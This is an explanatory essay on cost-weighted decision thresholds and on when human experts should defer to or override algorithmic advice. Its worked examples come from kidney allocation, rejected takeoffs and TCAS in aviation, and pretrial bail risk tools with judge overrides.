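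Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, trained models on past offers to predict the probability, p, that somebody accepts a kidney within the first 100 offers. Leaving a hard-to-place kidney in sequence has a cost of 1, and needlessly sending an easy one out of sequence has a cost of β. To minimize expected cost, a kidney should stay in sequence when p is at least 1/(1 + β). If p is 60%, keeping the kidney in sequence has an expected cost of 0.4. At β = 0.5 the threshold is 67%, and the kidney should go out of sequence because that has an expected cost of 0.3. At β = 1 the threshold is 50%, and the kidney should stay because sending it out has an expected cost of 0.6. If a miss means leaving a hard-to-place kidney in sequence, the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is 1/β, so at β = 0.5 a miss is twice as bad as a false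 alarm. If the advice is set at β = 0.5, someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should override "out of sequence" for this kidney. They should never override "in sequence" based on the same prediction, because p is then at least 67%, above their own threshold of 50%.

The system uses two models made of simple rules, such as a limit on the donor's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. For each group of kidneys that a rule picks out, the researchers calculated a 99% confidence interval for the share accepted early. A model recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. If only one model recommends an action, the system follows it. If neither does, or they recommend different actions, the system leaves the decision to a person.

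The costs affect who decides as well as what to do. One rule covers a group of fairly low-quality kidneys with an interval from 49.9% to 66.3%. At β = 0.5, the threshold is 67% and the whole interval is below it, so the model recommends sending the kidneys out of sequence. At β = 1, the threshold is 50%, which falls just inside the interval, so the model would abstain.

At β = 0.5, the system made a decision on 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys and deferred on the other 6.5%. It recommended out-of-sequence placement for 1,920 (70%) of 2,738 discarded kidneys of reasonable quality. But nobody knows how many of those would have found a recipient, because the data record only what happened.

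The interval measures uncertainty about a group's average, not about one kidney. If a group's rate of early acceptance is known to be close to 60%, the system sends all of its kidneys out of sequence at β = 0.5, although six in ten didn't need it. That is correct under the expected-cost rule. Deferring makes sense only when whoever takes over can do better than the best estimate. Pollack and colleagues used a more complex model as a stand-in for the human expert, and that model was right on 70% of the deferred kidneys. When only one of the simple models was confident, the system was right on 57% to 61% of kidneys, and the complex model on about 65%. So the system kept some cases that were harder than the ones it passed on.

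The researchers also had an AI agent compare 113 of the rules with the medical literature. It proposed reversing eight, all from "out of sequence" to "in sequence". Six concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys have been hard to place although recent studies suggest that selected ones last well after transplantation. The model learned how often people refused these kidneys, and those refusals may have been mistaken, which is a reason to override it whatever the value of β. The researchers leave to future work how to elicit β from the people who allocate organs.

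### Probabilities or ready-made advice

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that developers should usually keep the costs of misses and false alarms out of a model's training. They would train the model to give calibrated probabilities and let each user apply a threshold afterwards. The alternative is to penalise misses more heavily than false alarms during training and have everyone use a 50% cutoff on the resulting score. With unlimited data and computing power, both methods lead to the same decisions for a user whose costs match those penalties.

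Training is limited in practice, and developers add controls that discourage extreme predictions. Under the conditions Gans sets out, building in the costs weakens the reward for telling cases apart, so the model's probabilities bunch around the average. Suppose a model trained without costs gives half of all cases a probability of 10% and the other half 50%. If a miss costs 6 and a false alarm costs 4, the threshold is 40%, and the user should act only on the second half, which costs 130 over 100 cases. If training with costs moves the probabilities to 25% and 35%, neither reaches the threshold, so the user never acts and the cost rises to 180. Gans proves that, when this bunching happens, training without costs is at least as good for every user who minimises expected cost, whatever their costs.

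The proof depends on assumptions about how training works, and Gans notes that some common ways of weighting errors may violate them. It also assumes that users apply the right threshold without effort. If using a detailed probability takes attention, a coarser score can be better overall, as long as the attention saved is worth more than the information lost. As evidence that users struggle, Gans cites a study in which radiologists overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with less accurate judgments of their own.

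The weather games concern a slightly different choice, because their recommendations came from accurate probabilities and the designers applied costs only at the last step. No information was lost in training, but a user who sees only "salt" or "don't salt" loses the same kind of information. In Bolton and Katok's game, people handled probabilities well, choosing correctly about 80% to 90% of the time. But they had nothing else to attend to, and thresholds of 25% and 75% are easier to work with than one in six. In the salting game, many people who saw probabilities used too high a threshold.

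In Bolton and Katok's game, showing the probability together with a recommendation did nearly as well as showing whichever of the two worked better alone. In the salting game, showing both beat showing the recommendation alone at every false-alarm rate. Showing both also suits users whose costs differ from the adviser's, because they can see how close the case is to their own threshold, provided they know what it is. An aid could ask for the user's cost and loss, divide the cost by the loss to get the threshold, and still show the probability, but none of these experiments tried this.

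## Engine-failure warnings during takeoff

The costs of a miss and a false alarm stayed the same every night in the salting game, but during takeoff they change within seconds. As an aircraft gains speed, stopping becomes more dangerous and continuing becomes safer, so a pilot who should stop for an engine-failure warning at one speed should continue if the same warning comes a moment later.

The right response to an engine failure during takeoff depends on V1, the takeoff decision speed. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff (OGHFA SE)* (2022), a training page on an aviation-safety website, defines V1 as the highest speed at which a pilot can begin a rejected takeoff (one abandoned on the runway) and still stop before the runway ends. It also defines V1 as the lowest speed from which the aircraft can safely continue after an engine fails. The standard rule is to stop if an engine fails below V1,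 and to take off and make an emergency landing if it fails at or above V1.

V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. To abandon the takeoff, the pilot must have recognised the failure and begun to stop, usually by pulling back the throttles, by the time the aircraft reaches V1. According to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide and act. Near V1 the aircraft covers about 250 feet every second (Inagaki, 1997, *ヒューマンマシンシステム* [Human-machine systems]).

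### Costs on either side of V1

The costs in this table are illustrative. One unit is the cost of an unnecessary stop at low speed, which causes a delay and perhaps a brake inspection.

| Action | Well below V1, engine failed | Well below V1, engine fine | Above V1, engine failed | Above V1, engine fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Well below V1, the extra cost of a miss is 100 − 1 = 99 and the extra cost of a false alarm is 1, so the threshold probability is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If the warning is right 80% of the time, the pilot should stop. Even if it were right only 5% of the time, the probability of a real failure would still be above the threshold.

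Above V1, stopping costs 200 on average because the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. Continuing with a failed engine costs only 5 because most aircraft can fly with one engine out. The extra cost of a miss is therefore 5 − 200 = −195, so no probability of engine failure justifies stopping. With the same warning, which is right four times in five, continuing costs 4 on average and stopping costs 200. The pilot still needs the warning to handle the aircraft correctly in the air.

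The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises pilots not to stop after V1 unless they conclude that the aircraft is unsafe to fly. This condition differs from an engine failure and has different costs. Suppose that taking off in an aircraft that can't fly costs 2,000 and stopping still costs 200. The threshold is then 200/2,000, or 10%, so a pilot should stop if the chance that the aircraft can't fly is above 10%. An engine-failure warning alone normally leaves that chance far lower.

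### A loud bang after V1

SKYbrary describes a case in which the captain's rule was reasonable but his estimate of the danger was wrong. A three-engine passenger jet reached V1 at 164 knots. About two seconds later, the crew heard a loud bang and felt severe vibrations. The captain called for a rejected takeoff 1.3 seconds after the bang and pulled back the power levers 0.8 seconds after that, when the aircraft was travelling at 172 knots. It left the runway at about 40 knots and stopped 120 metres beyond the end with a collapsed nose wheel. Some passengers suffered slight injuries during the evacuation.

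The bang came from a compressor stall, a disruption of the airflow through an engine. Investigators concluded that the aircraft could have taken off safely on its other two engines. The captain knew that an engine failure did not justify stopping after V1, but he didn't recognise the noise and thought it might be a bomb. He had once witnessed a fatal accident and decided never to take off if he suspected structural damage.

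The captain was partly right about the consequences of stopping. He had chosen a higher thrust setting than the takeoff required, so the aircraft reached V1 earlier and had more runway left. His main mistake was to overestimate the chance that the aircraft couldn't fly. None of the crew had experienced a compressor stall in a large engine or learned what one was like from their manuals or simulator training.

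### How often the decision goes wrong

Other crews have made similar mistakes. The FAA and the aviation industry analysed 74 rejected takeoffs in which the aircraft overran the runway. According to SKYbrary, in some of them the crew doubted that the aircraft could fly, or heard bangs or felt vibrations that investigators later attributed to engine stalls or failures.

Engine malfunctions also lead to accidents in other phases of flight. *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response (PSM+ICR)* (Flight Safety Foundation, 1999) presents a study that American and European aerospace industry associations conducted at the FAA's request. They examined cases in which a crew responded wrongly to a malfunction that should have been harmless. Such cases caused about three accidents a year worldwide in commercial service, and two more in training. The rate per departure had stayed about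 the same for many years, although engines had become much more reliable. This suggests that crews were responding wrongly to a larger share of malfunctions.

Part of the report's explanation is that many pilots now have little or no experience of a real engine failure. Simulator training covers a loss of thrust at V1 but often leaves out the noise and vibration that lead to mistakes. Crews still handle the vast majority of malfunctions correctly.

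More reliable engines also lower the base rate of failures, so a smaller share of warnings will be real. If failures became ten times rarer and false warnings stayed as common, warnings that used to be right 90% of the time would be right only 47% of the time. Well below V1, pilots should still stop, because 47% is far above the illustrative threshold of 1%.

Inagaki's 1997 article quotes a common estimate that continuing the takeoff would have prevented 80% of the accidents that followed rejected takeoffs. The estimate covers only stops that ended in accidents, not those that ended safely and may have prevented a crash, so it does not mean that 80% of decisions to stop are wrong.

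### When the computer should decide

If pilots have so little time, a computer could make the decision for them. Inagaki used a probability model, published in 2000, to prove that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority over it.

Inagaki's model starts with an engine-failure alert, which may be correct or a false alert from the sensor. The pilot may judge the alert correctly, judge it wrongly or hesitate. Misjudgements are possible because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation, including the aircraft's speed. Inagaki compares the expected loss, given the alert, when the pilot has authority with the expected loss when the computer has it.

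He reaches three conclusions:

- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Very close to V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate because they can't tell whether the engine has failed.
- Between those speeds, the choice depends on the situation.

Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that 90% of alerts are real. The computer stops the aircraft after every alert, while the pilot always makes the right decision in the end but hesitates for a couple of seconds 20% of the time. The delay does no harm well below V1, but just below V1 it means that the pilot begins to stop too late.

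| | Well below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a prompt stop | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of a late stop | 1 | 200 |
| Expected cost if the computer decides | 1 | 10 |
| Expected cost if the pilot decides | 0.9 | 43.2 |

At low speed, the pilot does better than the automation by recognising false alerts and continuing. Just below V1, the pilot's occasional late stops do far more harm than the pilot prevents by avoiding unnecessary stops. Giving authority to the pilot or to the automation works equally well when a late stop is about 1.6 times as harmful as a prompt one. If the pilot hesitates only 2% of the time, this ratio rises to 6.6. In this example, a pilot who never hesitates should keep authority at every speed.

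The result also depends on what a pilot does after hesitating. If the pilot continues the takeoff instead of stopping late, and continuing with an engine that failed just before V1 costs 20, the pilot's expected cost falls from 43.2 to 10.8, almost as low as the computer's. So in this example, automation loses much of its advantage if pilots can learn not to stop late.

Inagaki's conclusion conflicts with human-centred automation, a widely held principle of aviation design that a person must always have final authority. One reason for the principle is that computers can fail. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) consider this problem for cars in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. Automatic braking prevents more accidents than a warning that relies on the same sensors, because drivers may ignore a warning. But when the sensors are wrong, the car may brake suddenly on a clear road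 and another car may hit it from behind. False alarms are therefore more harmful when a computer acts on them than when it only warns the driver.

People may also be unwilling to let a computer take over. A 1999 study co-authored by Inagaki and Moray found that people trusted a system with this power more when it was more reliable, but left open whether they would accept one.

### "Go" and "Abort" instead of "Engine failure"

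When the display shows "Engine failure", the pilot must work out whether to stop (below V1) or continue (above it). Pilots sometimes get this wrong, so Inagaki suggested that the display also show "Go" or "Abort".

Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found in an experiment that a "Go" or "Abort" message after an engine failure was more effective than a conventional "Engine Failure" caution. But they describe these messages as "time-fragile" because correct advice can soon become wrong. For example, if "Abort" appears just below V1, the aircraft may pass V1 before the pilot reacts. They argue that this may affect pilots' trust in the system and confidence in themselves, and they propose a display that shows how quickly the advice will expire.

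Inagaki's 2003 chapter reports that, in experiments by the same three researchers, improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority pass between pilot and computer did. This supports his model, but accuracy is only a partial test because the model weighs errors by their costs.

Evidence from accidents is less clear about the value of better displays. The industry study found no clear link between the standard of engine-failure indications and the chance of a wrong response, and recommended more research. This doesn't contradict the experiment, because the study reviewed existing instruments, not displays that recommend an action. *The effect of an advisory system on pilots' go/no-go decision during take-off* describes promising results from a full-flight simulator test of another approach, a prototype that helps pilots judge how well the aircraft is accelerating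 and how quickly it could stop.

Some aircraft suppress warnings when stopping would be dangerous. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may not ring until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1. The delay removes a temptation to stop, but it also means that a silent bell during that time isn't reliable evidence that there is no fire.

### When the pilot can't check the alert

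When a pilot can't tell in time whether an alert is true, the pilot can treat it as true or as false. Inagaki and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman compared these two policies. *Trust and Intelligence for Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Inagaki, 2001) describes their conclusions about three cockpit alerts.

A pilot who gets an engine-failure caution during takeoff should treat it as false and continue, even if the engine failed before V1. Airlines already do this. The reason is that the aircraft may pass V1 while an unsure pilot hesitates, leaving too little time to stop safely, not that the alert is probably false.

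A pilot who gets a "pull up" alert from a ground proximity warning system should treat it as correct and climb. If the alert is false, the airline loses some time and money on an unnecessary climb and a second approach, but if it is true and the pilot keeps descending, the aircraft may hit the ground. Early versions of the system gave so many false alarms that some crews ignored it, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Inagaki's 1997 article mentions a crash in which the crew called the warning false and did nothing to avoid the ground.

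The third alert comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. In 2001 Inagaki thought that pilots who couldn't verify this advice should not necessarily follow it. Leaving the assigned flight path in crowded airspace might create conflicts with other aircraft, and controllers might find it hard to return the aircraft to that path. He described the question as disputed and called for more analysis.

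### Collision advice for two aircraft at once

The TCAS decision differs from the others because the result also depends on another crew. If both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate their advice, so one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Crews should respond within five seconds, and the aircraft will be closest to each other about 15 to 35 seconds after the advice.

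Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and each can climb or descend 400 feet before their paths cross. TCAS advises your aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The table shows the vertical distance between them as they pass.

| Your action | Other aircraft descends as advised | Other aircraft stays level | Other aircraft climbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb as advised | 800 feet | 400 feet | 0 |
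| Stay level | 400 feet | 0 | 400 feet |
| Descend | 0 | 400 feet | 800 feet |

If the other crew follows its advice to descend, climbing gives the most vertical separation, staying level gives half as much and descending gives none. A pilot advised to climb can override the advice by staying level or descending, and descending is far more dangerous. If there is a 95% chance that the other aircraft descends, a 3% chance that it stays level and a 2% chance that it climbs, the risk of having no vertical separation is 2% for climbing, 3% for staying level and 95% for descending.

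Evidence that the alert is false might justify staying level, but it doesn't justify descending. In this example, descending is safer than climbing only if the other aircraft is more likely to climb than to descend. The pilot would need evidence that the other crew will disobey its own TCAS advice, or that the other aircraft has no TCAS and is climbing.

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over southern Germany. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes how one crew followed its TCAS advice to descend. The other crew's TCAS advised a climb, but that crew also descended, after an air traffic controller told it to. The controller's instruction might have been a reason to doubt the TCAS advice, but it was not evidence that the other aircraft would climb. The first crew made the right choice given what it could expect of the other aircraft,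 but its safety depended on the other crew following TCAS as well.

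## Bail recommendations that judges may overrule

Pilots, airlines and regulators broadly agree on how bad each mistake during takeoff would be. People disagree much more about the mistakes in a bail hearing, where a judge decides whether an arrested person may go home until trial, must pay money to the court first, or must stay in jail. In many American courts, the judge first sees a risk score and a recommendation, which the judge may overrule.

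The condition here is misconduct, which researchers use to mean that a defendant misses a court date or commits a new crime if released. Acting means detaining the defendant or requiring money bail. A miss is releasing somebody who then commits misconduct, and a false alarm is detaining somebody who would not have committed any.

### From a score to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the best-known American tools. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works in Dane County, Wisconsin. It uses nine factors drawn from the defendant's age and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It produces separate scores for missing court, any new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct,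 to produce a recommendation. The county's tolerance for misconduct amounts to a ratio between the costs of misses and false alarms.

Officials can move the cutoff for a recommendation without changing the predictions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a Kentucky checklist that gave defendants 0 to 24 points. Court officers told judges only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14 points. That covered 90% of cases, although judges had been granting such release in only 32%. Recommending it only below 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. In effect, the legislature was asking judges to take needless detention more seriously.

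These tools predict only moderately well. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), cites AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random defendant who would commit misconduct than to a random one who wouldn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the scores follow the normal distributions of signal detection theory, these values correspond to a d' of about 0.5 to 0.9. With a neutral cutoff, the tools would correctly classify 60% to 67% of each kind of defendant, while the weakest aid in the laboratory experiments was right 60% of the time.

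Suppose that 16% of defendants would commit misconduct if released:

| AUC | Chance of misconduct after "detain" | After "release" | Cost ratios at which to follow both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 22% | 11% | 3.5 to 7.9 |
| 0.73 | 28% | 9% | 2.6 to 10.6 |

Even with the better tool, nearly three in four defendants recommended for detention would have behaved. A judge with no other evidence should follow its recommendations only if a miss is between 2.6 and 10.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

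### Disputed costs and invisible errors

The law doesn't set the cost ratio. According to Albright, the legal aim is to set the lowest bail that ensures court appearance and public safety, but this doesn't specify how much risk justifies taking away a person's liberty. Detention before trial can affect whether a defendant is convicted, and about two thirds of American jail inmates are awaiting trial. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) also mentions the argument that cash bail discriminates against defendants with little money. A growing number of states are replacing cash bail with risk assessment.

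Misses also vary greatly in how bad they are. If a missed court date is as bad as a needless detention, the threshold for detaining somebody is a 50% chance that they will miss one. If a violent crime is 20 times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold is a 4.8% chance that they will commit one. A single recommendation that covers both risks has to combine them somehow. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold a normative matter, which data can't settle.

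The data also record misses but not false alarms. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of the 700 commit misconduct. The records show 105 misses and no false alarms, because a person in jail has no chance to offend or miss court. The true number of false alarms could be anything from 0 to 300. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the judge's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

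Judges may lean towards detention because mistaken detentions are hard to see. Albright's model assumes that judges care only about damage to their reputation. If a judge releases a defendant without requiring money and the defendant commits a crime, the judge seems to have made a mistake. If the judge requires money and the defendant pays and then commits a crime, the judge seems to have been right. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody can tell whether the judge was right. A judge who learned only from visible mistakes would therefore learn only to be stricter.

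Researchers can try to infer from a judge's decisions how many times worse the judge considers a miss than a false alarm. Suppose a court randomly assigns cases to two judges who rank defendants by risk in the same way. The strict judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 72 of them (12%) commit misconduct. The lenient judge releases 700, and 98 (14%) do. The lenient judge's 100 extra releases led to 26 more cases of misconduct, so the defendants the judges disagree about have an average risk of 26%. Detaining someone at that risk makes sense if a miss is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. The strict judge's ratio is therefore above 2.8, and the lenient judge's is below it. Using the 12% average for everyone the strict judge releases would wrongly give a ratio of about 7, because that average includes many people who were never close to being detained.

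The calculation does not work if one judge is better than another at spotting risk, or if a judge responds to something other than the harms to defendants and the public.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe their Dane County experiment as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. For randomly chosen cases, the judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation. In the others the researchers calculated the recommendation but didn't show it. The choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed slightly updated data, covering 1,891 cases:

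| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Released against "cash bail" | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Required cash against "release" | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Required cash, all cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge overrode about half of the "cash bail" recommendations and one in nine of the "release" recommendations. Seeing the recommendations made the judge agree with them somewhat more often, but hardly changed the overall share of defendants who had to pay cash bail. It also did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong.

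The last result needs explaining because nobody knows how many false alarms there were. Suppose that, per 1,000 defendants, the judge alone releases 600 who behave, and the judge with recommendations releases 620. Random assignment means that both groups should contain the same number of defendants who would behave if released. The recommendations must then have spared 20 such people from cash bail, whatever the total number of false alarms. The researchers observe the change in misses directly, so they can combine the two changes using any cost ratio.

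Comparing the judge with the PSA acting alone is harder, because no court let the PSA decide. The two would differ in the 195 cases where the judge alone released a defendant against the recommendation and in the 89 where the judge required cash against it. Let m be the number of the 195 who committed misconduct, and x the number of the 89 who would have done so if released. Working through the misses and false alarms in these cases, the PSA alone would be cheaper at a cost ratio of R if

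(m − x) × (R + 1) > 106

The 106 is the number of extra defendants from whom the PSA would require cash (195 − 89). For the PSA to do better, m must exceed x by more than 53 if a miss and a false alarm count equally, or by at least 11 if a miss counts nine times as much. Court records show m but not x, so the data give only a range for m − x. Ben-Michael and colleagues provide a test that identifies the cost ratios at which each system is better and those at which the evidence is ambiguous.

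With misses and false alarms weighted equally, the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crimes, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have misbehaved. A large language model also did worse than the judge. The judge may not be better if a miss is considered many times as bad as a false alarm, because the PSA's extra false alarms would then matter less.

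### Judges who are strict and judges who are wrong

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) suggests that most judges would do better to follow the algorithm. In the large mid-Atlantic city it studies, judges often overrode a risk assessment, sometimes to release defendants and sometimes to detain them. The paper compares the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share. For a judge who releases 70% of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 70% whom the algorithm scores as safest.

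Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate removes the effect of the cost ratio. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because they are stricter or more lenient will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that release rate. A higher misconduct rate means that the judge is releasing the wrong people. The researchers estimated what detained defendants would have done by extrapolating from misconduct rates across judges, who were assigned cases nearly at random.

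On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% figure in the version they published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for similar defendants, so you can't identify them from their override rates. The two groups used their own evidence differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The others also detained more low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, and this didn't detectably reduce misconduct.

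This finding is compatible with the Wisconsin trial's because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues move the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge, so they test how well it ranks defendants, while Ben-Michael and colleagues test recommendations made with the county's chosen cutoff. A tool could rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse recommendations if its cutoff doesn't suit the costs of misses and false alarms. The tools, places and judges also differed, and the Wisconsin judge may have been skilled.

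### Advice that changes decisions without adding information

Kentucky's judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the 2011 law, and the law didn't change how officers calculated it. If recommendations affected judges only by informing them, adding one should have made no difference.

Albright tested this with about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, as the comparison group. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise in the high-risk group. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point cutoff, before and after the law, and found that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 6.2 percentage points from a baseline of 16%, a relative increase of about 40%.

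The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of the change might come from judges who had ignored it before. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions near the cutoff by 4.6 to 6.2 points, which is the 30–40% in the paper's headline result. Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk points. Judges hardly needed a label to know that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

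Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation to release a defendant can share the blame with the state if the defendant then commits a crime. A miss therefore does less harm to the judge, which raises the judge's threshold for requiring money. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Judges may have accepted the legislature's view of how serious each kind of error is, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. Giving a reason was easy, though, since a few words such as "flight risk" were enough, and judges still required money in roughly half of the cases in which the law recommended none.

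### How a penalty moves the threshold

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person for whom departing from a recommendation itself carries a penalty. In the simplest version, which the paper adds as an extension, any departure carries the same fixed penalty, d, such as extra paperwork, an audit or criticism. Let p be the probability of misconduct, given the recommendation and everything else the judge knows.

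After a recommendation to detain, detaining costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, and releasing costs p × C_miss + d. The judge should detain when the first is smaller, which gives

threshold after "detain" = (C_FA − d) / (C_FA + C_miss)

After a recommendation to release, the penalty falls on detaining instead, so that costs (1 − p) × C_FA + d, while releasing costs p × C_miss. This gives

threshold after "release" = (C_FA + d) / (C_FA + C_miss)

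Suppose a miss costs 4, a false alarm costs 1 and the penalty for overriding the tool, d, is 0.5. Without the penalty, the threshold for detention is a 20% risk. With it, the threshold is 10% if the tool recommends detention and 30% if it recommends release. The judge therefore detains a defendant with a 15% risk if the tool recommends detention and releases the defendant if it recommends release, even though the 15% estimate already takes the recommendation into account. If d reaches 1, the judge never overrides a recommendation to detain, even when certain that the defendant is harmless.

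In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, judges are penalized for departing from the recommendation only when the departure turns out badly. The thresholds move in the same directions, but a judge who is certain of the outcome can override without expecting a penalty. Moving the threshold after "detain" from 20% to 10% would require a penalty of 5 for each miss, which is larger than the loss from the miss itself.

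The penalty may apply in only one direction. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a judge who jails a harmless defendant against advice is unlikely to be criticized, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. If releasing against advice carries a penalty of 0.5 and detaining against advice carries none, the thresholds for detention are 10% after a "detain" recommendation and 20% after a "release" recommendation. The judge will then respond correctly to "release" recommendations but accept too many "detain" recommendations.

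The harm depends on which recommendations the judge stops overriding. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the tool each see a different number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the defendant commits misconduct if the two add up to at least 1. The tool recommends detention when its number is above one half. Half of these defendants commit misconduct, far more than in real courts. With a cost ratio of 4, the costs per 1,000 defendants, in units of one needless detention, are:

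| Judge | Cost |
|---|---|
| Has no recommendation | 400 |
| Sees the recommendation and pays no penalty | 200 |
| Never overrides "detain" | 225 |
| Never overrides "release" | 600 |
| Never overrides either | 625 |

A judge who is too afraid to override "detain" loses little here, because the resulting errors are the less serious kind, but one who never overrides "release" does worse than a judge with no tool. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving a recommendation less often if people follow it too readily, and giving none in uncertain cases. They prove that if departing from a neutral "don't know" carries no penalty, there is always a recommendation policy that does at least as well as the judge alone or the tool alone, whichever is better.

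A penalty can also improve decisions if the judge would otherwise weigh the costs wrongly. Suppose the public's cost ratio is 4, but fear of bad press makes a judge act as if it were 9, which lowers the threshold from 20% to 10%. If a recommendation to release removes that fear, the threshold returns to 20%. Kentucky's law may have worked like this, or it may have led judges to release people they had good reason to hold. The rise in lenient decisions is consistent with both explanations.

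### Losing standing by following advice

Agreeing with an aid can also put people at a disadvantage. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. The evaluator saw every worker's accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

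Workers switched in 26.2% of cases when their switching was visible and 30.5% when it wasn't, and visibility lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. It didn't make them more selective about when to follow the AI. They knew that the evaluator had been told to judge them on expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task, and assuring them that the evaluator knew of their good record didn't help. When Almog let workers choose a trait to highlight in public feedback, those whose feedback would also show their AI use were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgment.

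Their fear was reasonable. Almog asked returning workers to rate others, and the raters penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on choosing accurate partners.

A penalty for following advice reverses the signs in the formulas. With the same costs as before and a penalty of 0.5 for agreeing, the threshold would be 30% after "detain" and 10% after "release", so the judge would override both recommendations too often. Almog suggests that judges might face this pressure if colleagues can see that they rarely overrule the risk score. The press might put the opposite pressure on them after a release goes wrong, as a jury might on a radiologist who overruled software and missed a cancer. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on whether other people see how the judge decides or only what happens afterwards.

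Elections provide some evidence that judges are under pressure to detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The harm of a crime or a needless detention is the same before and after an election, so the judges were probably responding to their own stake in the election.

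### Bias or an honest difference over costs

A judge who often releases people against advice and rarely detains them against advice may be careless about crime, or may value liberty more than the official who set the cutoff. The weather experiments showed that a user whose costs differ from the adviser's should override in one direction. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes treating lopsided errors in algorithmic decisions as a possible sign that the people responsible are serving their own interests, and as grounds for requiring them to disclose more. Lopsided errors are a reasonable basis for asking questions but weak evidence of bad faith, because expected-cost reasoning itself produces them whenever the costs are unequal.

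The two explanations do predict different thresholds. An honest judge has one threshold, and a recommendation changes only the probability to which the judge applies it. A penalty makes the threshold depend on the recommendation:

| Judge | Threshold after "detain" | With no recommendation | After "release" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio 4, no penalty | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Cost ratio 9, no penalty | 10% | 10% | 10% |
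| Ratio 4, penalty for any override | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Ratio 4, penalty for releasing against "detain" | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Ratio 4, penalty for following advice | 30% | 20% | 10% |

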